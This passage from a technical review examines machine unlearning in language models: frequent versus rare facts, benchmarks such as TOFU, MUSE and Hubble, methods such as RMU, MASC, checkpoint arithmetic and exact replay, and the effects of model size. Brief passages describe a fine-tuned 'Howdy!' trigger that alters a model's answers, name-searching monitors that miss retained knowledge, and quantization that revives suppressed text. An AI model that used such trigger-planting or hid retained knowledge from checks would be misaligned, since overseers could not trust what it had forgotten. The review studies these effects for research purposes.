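The counts from Dolma are imperfect. *Othello* is in the low group because the researchers searched for its full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which occurred near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. The labels "low" and "high" are also relative to the type of fact. Aruba and its capital are in the low group for capitals, but they occur together 44,341 times, about twice the median for high-count books. Most requests to delete personal data would concern facts much rarer than these.

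Frequent facts may be hard to remove for reasons other than their frequency, because nobody assigned the counts at random. For example, the high-count general questions include which continent Canada is in, which a model could infer from many other things it knows. The low-count ones include who published the video game *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*.

Whether the answer is a proper noun may also affect how easily a fact is removed. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent on Mistral-7B raised the loss on proper nouns more than twice as much as on common nouns. In the general questions, frequent answers include common nouns such as "beer" and "news", while rare ones include proper nouns such as "Namco" and "ESPN". Noun type could therefore account for some of the difference between frequent and rare facts in that set,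 but not for capitals, where every answer is a place name.

Well-known facts also have more connections to other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested models with 27 and 31 billion parameters on facts that the models could infer from others they knew. Unlearning was more effective when it removed some of those other facts along with the target. A well-known fact could therefore be hard to remove because a model can infer it from related facts, even if how often it appeared in training had no direct effect.

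Evidence on varied wording seems to conflict with the biography results. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on invented facts, using either one description of each fact or several. In 44 of 48 comparisons, unlearning worked at least as well after training on several descriptions as after training on one. But they varied the wording of both the facts to be removed and the facts to be kept, and scored how well a method removed the first set while preserving the second, so some of the improvement could come from the retained facts becoming more robust. Krishnan and colleagues instead compared how much of the targeted information survived.

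Wu and colleagues also found that when they tried to remove one fact from a passage, in most tests the model lost the facts it was meant to keep at about the same rate. Biographies of famous people often put several facts in one passage, so how hard a fact is to remove may depend on how the training text is arranged as well as how often the fact occurs.

How hard a sample is to remove also depends on properties of the model. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that hard-to-remove samples relied on longer pathways through the model's later layers. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a method can appear better simply because researchers tested it on easier samples. Comparisons between model sizes could be misleading for the same reason if each model has a different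 forget set.

### Popular facts in later experiments

A later study, *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect of popularity depends on how a model learned the fact. It compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with a copy fine-tuned on the facts in the study's benchmark, and measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for each fact's subject and answer. The table gives accuracy, as judged by another language model, before and after gradient ascent on facts about cities.

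| Model | Facts removed | Accuracy on those facts: before | After | Accuracy on other facts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Rare | 58.4% | 36.8% | 83.9% | 67.0% |
| Pretrained | Popular | 91.5% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 77.3% | 50.7% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 86.2% | 26.1% | 86.2% | 55.5% |

Popular facts resisted removal in the pretrained model, as Krishnan and colleagues would predict. In the fine-tuned model they fell much further than rare facts, although removing them did more damage to other knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues found that popular facts also resisted removal in the fine-tuned model when the learning rate was low. Whether popular or rare facts are harder to remove can therefore depend on the strength of the unlearning as well as the source of the knowledge.

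Two measures again gave conflicting results in the same experiment. After unlearning, the word overlap between the pretrained model's answers about popular facts and the reference answers rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while judged accuracy fell. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the higher overlap as the model improving on those facts, but a change in the model's phrasing could raise the overlap without any gain in knowledge.

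Popularity may also affect which kinds of test detect the remaining knowledge. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, used NPO and other methods to remove facts about Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B. They then described him without naming him and asked the model to choose another fact about the same person. They used only questions the original model had answered correctly. After NPO, the model did badly on direct questions but got 64.9% of the indirect ones right, and it named Musk in its written reasoning in 92.2% of cases.

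When Maharjan and Liu repeated the test on other people, models named the popular ones in more than 74% of cases. The models never named the obscure people, but still chose the right fact about them 60–90% of the time. A monitor that searched for forbidden names would miss those cases. However, some of the correct choices may come from guessing or ruling out the alternatives, and estimating how many would require a reference model.

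Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that connections between facts can increase or decrease what a model recalls after unlearning, depending on the method. They tested four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on the Harry Potter books and on US senators, and scored each prompt by how many well-connected names it contained. Before unlearning, the models recalled more on high-scoring prompts. They still did, though less strongly, after a method that trains the model to give generic continuations. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they recalled less on high-scoring prompts. The score depends on the prompt's wording, so it does not measure training frequency, but the reversal counts against a rule that prominent facts are always harder to remove.

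The same study has mixed results on size. Shah and colleagues tested how much more the models recalled when a prompt appealed to authority, for instance by addressing the model as a Hogwarts records official. They report that after gradient ascent was used to unlearn Harry Potter, larger models recovered less. But they divided each model's gain by its score on the direct question, and the smaller models had lower scores. In percentage points, the gains were nearly the same at all four sizes, between 15.7 and 17.0.

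Only two of the four models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, come from the same generation of one model family. After both unlearning methods, the authority prompts raised recall about senators more in the 13B model than in the 7B model. The gains were 18.3 points for 13B and 2.3 for 7B after the generic-continuation method, and 16.7 and 13.3 after gradient ascent. For Harry Potter, the prompts raised recall less in the 13B model after gradient ascent. After the generic-continuation method, they lowered it by 5.3 points in the 13B model and raised it by 1.0 point in the 7B model.

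## Unlearning text that was added on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing frequent and rare real facts by adding the text they later try to remove. They then know how often the model trained on that text, and they can compare the result with a model that never trained on it. Most benchmarks add the text by fine-tuning an existing model, which takes little compute. Hubble is unusual because it adds the text during pretraining.

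### Text added by fine-tuning

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers using the benchmark fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model takes little compute to make because it is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

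The main test of forgetting uses a truth ratio, calculated for each question:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

Maini and colleagues adjust each probability for the answer's length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.5, R is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. They reword the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. They then use a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model's ratios have the same distribution as the reference model's. They tried four unlearning methods and found none effective.

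In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text, fine-tuning one 7B model on recent BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books. They chose models that had not trained on this material before. The table gives some of their results for the news articles. All scores are out of 100 and measure word overlap with the correct text or answer.

| Model | Recitation of forget set | Questions on forget set | Questions on retain set |
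|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing retain-set outputs | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

The reference model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never trained on, because it can guess some answers and many of its wrong answers share common words with the correct ones. A score of zero is therefore too low for an unlearned model, and the model that scored zero here could no longer answer anything. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set scored close to the reference model on the forget-set questions, but it halved the score on the questions the model was meant to keep answering.

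Most methods also left signs that the model had trained on the articles. Some barely raised the loss on them, so it stayed lower than on comparable unseen articles, while others raised it far above that level. Lee and colleagues tested only 7B models and left other sizes to future work.

Model suites with public training data also let researchers check that the target was new to the model. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, chose OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B for this reason. In one test, they fine-tuned the models on 52,000 ordinary instructions and 5,000 altered ones, in which the word "Howdy!" triggered a science-fiction answer. If the behaviour survives unlearning, it can't have come from pretraining. But they used only one model from each family, so their results don't isolate the effect of size.

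Text added by fine-tuning may also be a poor stand-in for what a model learns in pretraining. The model learns this text last, from a small dataset that contains little else. Borisiuk and colleagues found, using facts about cities, that the same unlearning method can give very different results on a pretrained model and on a fine-tuned copy of it.

### Hubble's test on text from pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, including the planted texts. They ran the test once on passages from little-read books and once on invented biographies, dividing each collection into three groups.

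| Group | Copies in training | Goal after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 256 (half of these texts) | Match the standard model, which trained on no planted text |
| Keep | 256 (the other half) | No change |
| Unseen | 0 | No change |

The Keep texts come from the same source as the Forget texts and have the same number of copies. The researchers split the texts between the two groups at random. The Keep texts represent people whose biographies are in the training data but who have not asked for removal. For passages, the researchers measured the average log-likelihood per token. For biographies, they gave the model everything before a detail and checked whether it chose the correct detail from a list.

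They tested three methods. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, it pushes the representations of forget text towards a random direction and holds those of retain text near their original values. The loss has the form

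$$\left\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\right\rVert^2 + \alpha\left\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\right\rVert^2$$

where h is the representation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's representation, u is the random direction and c sets how far to push. Later layers then receive signals that have little to do with the text.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced Representation Rerouting to stop chat models from giving harmful answers. The method trains a model until its representations of unwanted text no longer point in a similar direction to the original ones. Unlike RMU, it doesn't set a target for the new representations.

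SatImp is a weighted form of gradient ascent that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, developed. If the model gives a token probability p, the push on that token has weight

$$w = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$$

The first factor lowers the weight once the model has mostly stopped predicting the token, which limits the damage from ordinary gradient ascent. The second gives more weight to tokens that are harder to predict. When Yang and colleagues labelled the TOFU answers by hand, the words that carried the content, such as the name of a university, tended to have lower probabilities than the rest. With β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1, one of the settings used for Hubble, the weight peaks at 0.067 when p is about 0.83 and falls to 0.001 at p = 0.999. Text that a model has memorised almost perfectly therefore gets little weight at first.

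No method reached the goal with any of the settings tried. All made the model more like the standard model on the Forget texts, but they also lowered its scores on the Keep and Unseen texts. SatImp came closest. In these runs the retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the methods had no examples of the neighbours they were supposed to protect. Wei and colleagues then used the Keep texts themselves as the retain set. No method met the goals for both the Keep and the Unseen texts, even though this change should make the task much easier.

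SatImp's lead may not be due to its loss weights. In these experiments it could change every parameter in the model, while RMU could change only three layers and Representation Rerouting trained a small set of added parameters. The number of combinations of settings tried also differed: 54 for RMU, 18 for SatImp and 8 for Representation Rerouting.

The standard model is also an imperfect reference for the biographies, because it never learned their template. A true reference model would have trained on all the planted text except the Forget group, so it would have learned the template from the other people's biographies. To match the standard model, a method therefore has to remove slightly more than a deletion would require. A better goal would be the original model's score on the Unseen biographies, which differ from the Forget ones only by chance and the number of copies. The imperfect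 reference does not excuse the damage to the Keep group, and it should hardly affect the results for the book passages, which follow no template.

Wei and colleagues report unlearning results only for the 8B model, so the comparison of sizes remains undone. Hubble already includes the 1B models needed for it, one trained on the same planted texts and one standard. A researcher could hold the number of copies constant by testing both sizes on texts with 256 copies, but the 8B model will probably have memorised those texts more strongly. The researcher could instead match the strength of memorisation. For book passages, the 1B model with 64 copies and the 8B model with 16 had almost the same membership-inference score. If the passages were still harder to unlearn from the 8B model in that comparison, stronger memorisation would be a less likely explanation.

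In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) provide another reference pair, but again at only one size. They trained 6.9B models with and without filtering out text related to biological weapons.

### Margin self-correction at four sizes

The most direct evidence about size comes from Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. Their method, MASC, lowers the probability of a forget-set token only while the model clearly prefers it to the alternatives. In the TOFU experiments, it compares the original token with the ten most likely other tokens:

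$$q = \frac{p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}} + p_{\text{ten alternatives}}}$$

If the original token has a probability of 0.60 and the alternatives have a combined probability of 0.20, q is 0.75. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so MASC keeps lowering q. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. Training stops when no more than 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample of the forget set have q above the threshold.

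This rule limits the chance of exact recitation. If at least 27 tokens of a 50-token answer have probabilities at or below the threshold of 0.7, the probability of randomly sampling the whole answer is at most 0.7²⁷, or about 1 in 15,000. But a token with a probability of 0.69 is still the model's first choice, so the rule alone does not prevent recitation under greedy decoding. It also does not guarantee that the model won't give the same information in other words.

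To study size, Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, then removed a tenth of the authors using either MASC or SimNPO. They measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones, first on the original questions (verbatim recall) and then on reworded questions (paraphrased recall). They fitted each score with a power law:

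$$\text{score} = C \times N^{a}$$

N is the number of parameters, and doubling it multiplies the score by 2 to the power a. The score would double if the exponent a were 1 and stay the same if it were 0. The last column of the table applies the fitted exponents to the full range, a 14-fold increase in size.

| Score | Exponent | Change per doubling | 7B score divided by 0.5B score |
|---|---|---|---|
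| Verbatim recall before unlearning | 0.269 | +20% | 2.03 |
| Paraphrased recall before unlearning | 0.111 | +8% | 1.34 |
| Verbatim recall after MASC | 0.018 | +1% | 1.05 |
| Paraphrased recall after MASC | −0.041 | −3% | 0.90 |
| Utility after MASC | 0.157 | +12% | 1.51 |
| Verbatim recall after SimNPO | −0.004 | −0.2% | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased recall after SimNPO | 0.019 | +1% | 1.05 |
| Utility after SimNPO | 0.149 | +11% | 1.48 |

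Fine-tuning therefore left the larger models with better recall, especially of the exact answers. After unlearning, recall was about the same at every size, while utility was higher in the larger models. Power laws fit the recall scores poorly after unlearning, as expected when recall barely varies with size.

MASC's flat trend may partly result from its stopping rule, which ends training when forgetting reaches a preset level. SimNPO has no such rule, so its flat trend is better evidence.

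A more serious problem is that models with equal scores may not have forgotten equally. Before fine-tuning, when none of the models had trained on the invented authors, the 0.5B model scored 0.198 on the original questions and the 7B model scored 0.425. Larger models presumably guess better and write answers that look more like the correct ones. After MASC, the fitted scores are about 0.39 for the 0.5B model and 0.41 for the 7B model. The small model's score is still nearly twice what it was before fine-tuning, while the large model's is slightly lower.

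The fair comparison is with a reference model of the same size, which would also have picked up the style of the answers from the retained authors. Di Gennaro and colleagues report a score of about 0.40 for the Llama 2 7B reference model. A similar score may therefore be about right for the 7B Qwen model but too high for the 0.5B one, in which case the larger model forgot more completely. Reference models for the Qwen sizes would settle this, and on TOFU each takes only a short fine-tuning run.

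The utility result describes how good the models were after unlearning, not how much they lost. Larger models are usually better to begin with, so they can lose more and still end up better than smaller ones. BalancedSubnet, for example, did more damage to the larger of the two Pythia models, but that model still had slightly lower perplexity afterward than the smaller one.

### Personal data in three Pythia models

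In a smaller study, *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Pythia itself to examine whether a developer could remove personal data without having the original records. They continued training the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models on ordinary text mixed with 500 samples of personal data. Each sample appeared 10 to 100 times in the mixture, and the models went through the mixture six times, so they trained on each sample 60 to 600 times.

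The method has three steps:

1. Train a separate model to reconstruct a text from the probabilities that a Pythia model gives for the next token.
2. Give the Pythia model sentences with made-up personal details, use the separate model to turn its output probabilities into new text, and have another language model mark the sensitive parts.
3. Fine-tune a small set of added parameters to raise the loss on the marked tokens and lower it on the rest.

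For comparison, the researchers also ran step 3 on the real personal data. The table shows the results when the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. "Revealed" is the percentage of personal details that appeared in the models' output.

| Model | Revealed: before | After, generated data | After, real data | Perplexity: before | After, generated data | After, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
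| 160M | 4.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 13.71 | 14.09 | 14.11 |
| 410M | 28.78 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 8.39 | 8.83 | 8.69 |
| 1.4B | 24.76 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 7.02 | 7.23 | 7.13 |

Before unlearning, the smallest, middle and largest models exactly reproduced 0.8%, 20.4% and 21.4% of the continuations, and afterwards they reproduced none. Generated data worked almost as well as the real data, which is encouraging for developers who no longer have the records. However, the method still partly depends on the original data, because it reuses the sentence templates of the personal records.

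Marking the sensitive tokens made a large difference to perplexity. When Zhou and colleagues instead applied gradient ascent to whole sequences in the 410M model, perplexity exceeded 40,000 at a similar level of privacy.

The results show no clear trend with size. Perplexity rose by 2.8%, 5.2% and 3.0% from the smallest model to the largest. The number of samples out of 500 that still revealed something was 12, 2 and 15, and differences that small could easily come from chance. In a second experiment, the ordinary text was a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.9 percentage points, which hints that unlearning harms the largest model more, but each size had only one reported result.

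The 160M model in the Wikipedia experiment had also memorised far less than the other two, so it had less to forget. Without a reference model never trained on the personal data, it is unclear whether the unlearned models behave normally on such text or noticeably avoid it.

### Whether the learning stage or the test explains the conflict

Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models kept more information after unlearning, but only when completing biographies, a format that was not in the forget set. Di Gennaro and colleagues found about the same recall at every size. Differences between the tests account for much of this conflict.

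Di Gennaro and colleagues used questions for fine-tuning, unlearning and testing. A reworded question is harder to suppress than the original, but still much closer to the forget set than a biography is, so their tests could miss the kind of information that the larger models kept in the earlier study.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can score low and still retain the text. They rounded the parameters of unlearned 7B models to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. After SimNPO had removed the Harry Potter books, the recitation score was 0. Rounding raised it to 71.3, compared with 94.0 for a rounded model without unlearning. For MASC the score stayed at 0.9. SimNPO had evidently suppressed the books without erasing them, so its flat trend on TOFU does not show that it erased equal amounts from the Qwen models.

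The stage at which a model learned the text could also matter. But Borisiuk and colleagues compared a pretrained model with its fine-tuned copy at only one size, so their results do not show that the learning stage changes the effect of size. Krishnan and colleagues' models are also not typical pretrained models, because they were trained only on biographies and questions, and the largest had less than half as many parameters as the smallest Qwen model.

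The choice of test is the better-supported explanation because it accounts for the pattern within Krishnan and colleagues' results, where the models had the same training and only the prompts differed. Hubble's 1B and 8B models could help check this explanation, since both learned the same biographies during pretraining. A researcher could unlearn some of those biographies using prompts that contain only a name, then test whether the 8B model recalls more than the 1B model when given the rest of the biography.

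## Using saved checkpoints and training records to remove data

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO start from the finished model and the forget set, without information about when the model learned the text. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the model and forget set are not enough, because the order of training affects what unlearning does.

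One study fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, changing only where in the training order the models saw a dataset that taught them to refuse unsafe requests. In all five models, gradient ascent removed the effect of that dataset most slowly when it came last. In the 8B Llama model, one pass of unlearning lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the dataset came first and by 2.9 when it came last.

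Their proof concerns linear regression, and a model with one parameter θ shows the idea. If the loss is (θx − y)², each step of gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the difference between two models by

$$1 + 2\eta x^2$$

If this factor is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Two models trained on the same data in different orders therefore diverge, so they cannot both stay close to one reference model. A divergence that keeps growing is a failure, but a small one may not be, because a different order would also produce a somewhat different reference model. The proof does not cover methods that use training records, such as checkpoints and the data order.

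### Subtracting what a checkpoint learns

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use old checkpoints in a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA):

1. Take a checkpoint from before the model trained on the target text, with parameters θ₀.
2. Fine-tune it on the forget set to get parameters θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the forget vector, an estimate of how the target changes a model.
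3. If a retain set is available, fine-tune the checkpoint on a sample of it to get θ₂. The difference θ₂ − θ₀ is the retain vector.
4. Subtract a multiple of the forget vector from the final model and add a multiple of the retain vector:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0) + \beta(\theta_2-\theta_0)$$

α and β set the sizes of the two changes. Rezaei and colleagues tried several values and kept the ones that did best on a small validation set. In this invented example, the model has only two parameters, α is 1 and there is no retain set.

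| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same checkpoint after training on the target | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Forget vector | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Final model | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Final model minus the forget vector | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The result is correct only if the target changed the final model in the same way that it changes the checkpoint. If the target had moved the final model by (0.2, −0.1), the correct answer would be (1.8, 2.6), and the method would have subtracted too much from the first parameter. A checkpoint from much earlier in training differs more from the final model, so its forget vector may be a worse estimate.

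Measuring the forget vector on the final model would avoid this problem, but that model has already been trained on the target data, so training it on the same data again reveals little about what the data originally changed. A developer also cannot release the old checkpoint instead, because it lacks everything the model learned later.

Developers usually keep checkpoints in case a training run fails, so they could use MSA on their own models. Anyone else needs published checkpoints, which Rezaei and colleagues say the OLMo and Pythia families provide. Removing pretraining text also requires knowing when the model first trained on it, from the data order or a similar record.

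### Model State Arithmetic on OLMo 2 7B

Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned an OLMo 2 7B model, pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, on TOFU's invented authors, then tried to remove what it had learned about a tenth of them. They computed forget vectors from checkpoints at 500, 2,207, 3,691 and 3,859 billion tokens, and from the model just before fine-tuning. The data to be removed was therefore always what the model had learned last, and only the age of the checkpoint varied.

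To score the results, they had GPT-4o compare each of the unlearned model's answers with the correct answer, some wrong answers and the reference model's answer, and choose the closest match. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of questions about removed authors for which GPT-4o did not choose the correct answer. "Matches reference" is the share for which it chose the reference model's answer. "Kept" is the share of questions about the other authors for which it chose the correct answer or the reference model's.

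| Method | Checkpoint | Forgotten | Matches reference | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| MSA | 500B tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| MSA | 2,207B tokens | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MSA | 3,691B tokens | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| MSA | 3,859B tokens | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| MSA | Just before the target | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Task vector | Final model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
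| NPO | None | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | None | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| SatImp | None | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The oldest checkpoint did clearly worse, especially at preserving knowledge about the other authors. But a checkpoint from about 300 billion tokens before the target worked as well as one from immediately before the target, so developers may not need to save checkpoints very often.

The task-vector method does the same subtraction but measures the forget vector on the final model. It retained about as much other knowledge as MSA but forgot much less of the target data, which is good evidence that the older checkpoint helps. When Rezaei and colleagues ran other unlearning methods on an earlier checkpoint of a 1B Llama model and transferred the resulting changes, the methods mostly performed worse, so the benefit seems to come from combining the checkpoint with subtraction.

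RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget set, did better than MSA at both forgetting and keeping other knowledge. This was partly because the RMU model refused to answer questions about the removed authors, and a refusal can reveal that someone asked for an author's removal. MSA's advantage is that its model behaves more like one that never trained on the authors.

Even so, its answers matched the reference model's less than half the time. The reference model scored 0.99, but this is not a realistic ceiling because one of the candidates was its own answer. A second reference model trained with a different seed would invent different details about authors it had never seen, and would probably score much lower. The measure is useful for ranking methods, but it does not show how far MSA is from complete removal.

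On RESTOR, a benchmark of false statements about real people and things, even the oldest checkpoint worked well. Fine-tuning on the false statements lowered the OLMo model's accuracy on questions about them from 49.8% to 37.6%. MSA raised accuracy back to 45.7% using the 500B checkpoint and 47.8% using the one just before the target. The best of the other methods, SatImp, reached 40.3%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false information produces an unusually distinctive forget vector.

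Rezaei and colleagues' experiment with books gave a more mixed result. They fine-tuned the model on 29 books, removed four, and used a membership-inference test to check whether the removed books still looked like training data. The reference model's AUC was 0.45. MSA gave 0.37 with the nearest checkpoint, 0.14 with the 500B checkpoint and 0.04 with the 2,207B one. Their main comparison counts any lower score as better, but at an AUC of 0.04, someone could identify the removed books almost perfectly by reversing the test's guesses. Their separate privacy measure reflects this problem because it counts errors in both directions, and by that measure the age of the checkpoint matters a good deal.

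All these targets came from fine-tuning, so the tests do not show that MSA can remove a passage that OLMo was trained on midway through pretraining. Rezaei and colleagues tested a slightly older target by fine-tuning a 1B Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. MSA still worked, but 20 million tokens is about 1% of the tokens between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints.

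The Llama model was also trained on TOFU twice, with web text in between. Checkpoints from before the first round of TOFU training worked best for removing the data. Using checkpoints from between the two rounds led to answers that a statistical test easily distinguished from the reference model's. If a passage appears many times in the pretraining data, the last checkpoint before its first appearance may be very early, and very early checkpoints were the least reliable in the OLMo tests.

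The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size. With forget vectors from the pretrained base model, answers matched the reference 39% of the time in the 1B Llama model and 45% in an 8B one. But these models come from different Llama releases, and the researchers tried different settings for each. Pythia would allow a better comparison because it has the same checkpoint steps at all eight sizes.

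### Rerunning training without the forgotten text

In exact replay, the developer returns to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the target data and repeats the rest of training without that data. This avoids having to estimate the data's effect. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes how to do this so that the result can be checked bit for bit, and a later revision adds tests on Pythia.

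Training programs often split a batch into microbatches, small groups of sequences that fit in a GPU's memory, and add up their effects before each update. X's program logs the following for each microbatch:

- a code that identifies its sequences and their order
- the random seed
- the learning rate
- the number of the update it belongs to, and whether it completes that update
- its length and a checksum for detecting damaged records

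To replay the run, the program loads the checkpoint's parameters and optimizer state, then processes the microbatches in their original order with the logged seeds and learning rates. It replaces each forgotten sequence with a dummy that has zero weight in the loss. If an update contains only forgotten sequences, the program skips it.

Using a dummy is called masking. A developer could instead drop the sequence and leave the batch smaller, or repack the data so that later sequences fill the gap. Suppose each batch has four sequences and the developer wants to remove B:

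| Treatment | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| Masking | A, dummy, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| Dropping | A, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| Repacking | A, C, D, E | F, G, H, I |

All three treatments remove B, but they can produce different models. If the program averages the loss over a batch, dropping B raises the weight of A, C and D from a quarter each to a third. X avoids this by adding up the losses. Dropping B can also change which random numbers the program uses for C and D. Repacking changes every later batch, so the model trains on the same texts at different points in training and with different learning rates.

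There is no single correct reference model for exact removal. X argues that a claim of exact removal must specify which alternative training run it refers to, and it uses masking. Masking a whole Pythia sequence can also remove documents that nobody asked to delete.

### Tests on Pythia 160M and 2.8B

The 2025 version of the study demonstrated exact replay on a tiny model running on an ordinary processor, and replayed only two updates. The revised version used Pythia 160M and 2.8B. It started from the finished models, at step 143,000, and trained each for one pass over a prepared set of Wikipedia text, with 16 sequences per update. The forgotten sequences came from this further training.

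X first replayed the 160M run without removing anything, and all 162 million parameters and the optimizer state matched the original. X then tested four forget sets, and each replayed model was identical to one from a separate training run with the same sequences masked. On the 2.8B model, X replayed the run once with nothing removed and once with a random 5% of the sequences removed, and both replays matched exactly.

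This is strong evidence that the procedure works under those conditions at both sizes, but it does not show that anyone can delete a Pile document from Pythia. Each test ran on a single GPU with fixed software, because adding numbers in a different order can change how the results are rounded. Biderman and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train even the 70M model, and X has not demonstrated exact replay on more than one GPU.

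A replay can remove the target's influence without matching bit for bit. If the checkpoint comes from before the target and the remaining data contain no copies of it, the new model cannot have learned from it, even if rounding differs. An exact match mainly helps with checking that the developer followed the stated procedure. Biderman and colleagues had already repeated the end of Pythia's pretraining with altered text in their pronoun experiment. According to the release page *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, O'Brien and colleagues published their checkpoints with the optimizer states needed for such a restart.

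A third test shows why an exact match is not evidence of forgetting. X fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on TOFU and replayed the run without a tenth of the dataset's authors. The average probability of correct answers about those authors fell only from 0.168 to 0.167. But the probability was only 0.165 for the remaining authors, compared with 0.880 for a publicly available model trained on them. X's model had probably learned very little about any of the authors, so there was almost nothing to forget. X makes no claim about forgetting from this test.

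### Storage and the cost of starting early

The log takes 32 bytes per microbatch, so even a separate record for each of Pythia's 146 million training sequences would need only about 4.7 gigabytes. Checkpoints are much larger. X estimates about 10 bytes per parameter for the parameters and optimizer state together, which comes to roughly 120 gigabytes per checkpoint for a 12B model and 17 terabytes for 143 checkpoints.

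That is still far less than an older method, amnesiac unlearning, would need. Rezaei and colleagues explain that this method saves the change made by every update that might later need undoing. At 2 bytes per parameter, saving all 143,000 updates of a 12B model would take about 3.4 petabytes.

Replay mainly requires compute, and how much depends on when the target data first appeared in training. The table uses EleutherAI's published Pythia checkpoints to estimate how much of the original pretraining a developer would have to repeat.

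| Step at which the target first appeared | Last checkpoint before it | Steps to repeat | Share of the run | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 256 | 142,744 | 99.8% | 299B |
| 22,461 | 22,000 | 121,000 | 84.6% | 254B |
| 71,500 | 71,000 | 72,000 | 50.3% | 151B |
| 122,500 | 122,000 | 21,000 | 14.7% | 44B |
| 142,500 | 142,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1B |

The share of training that must be repeated is the same at every model size, but each repeated step takes far more computation for the 12B model than for the 70M model. Saving checkpoints more often would hardly help, because after step 1,000 the gap between checkpoints adds less than 1% of the run to the replay. The developer has to repeat everything from the last checkpoint before the target appeared to the end of training. The 2025 version of X's study gave the time between two checkpoints as the worst case for replay, which is true only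 if the target appeared after the second-to-last checkpoint. The revised version accepts that scattered deletions can require almost a full rerun.

Repeated text makes this likely. If k copies are scattered at random through training, the first one appears on average after 1/(k + 1) of the run, so the average share to repeat is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

The expected share of training to repeat is 50% for one copy, 86% for six and 94% for 16. The same formula applies to deletion requests for k different texts with one copy each. A developer who collects 100 such requests would have to repeat about 99% of training, but could handle them all in one rerun. X's test with a random 5% of sequences must also have required repeating nearly the whole run, because some of those sequences almost certainly appeared in the first few updates.

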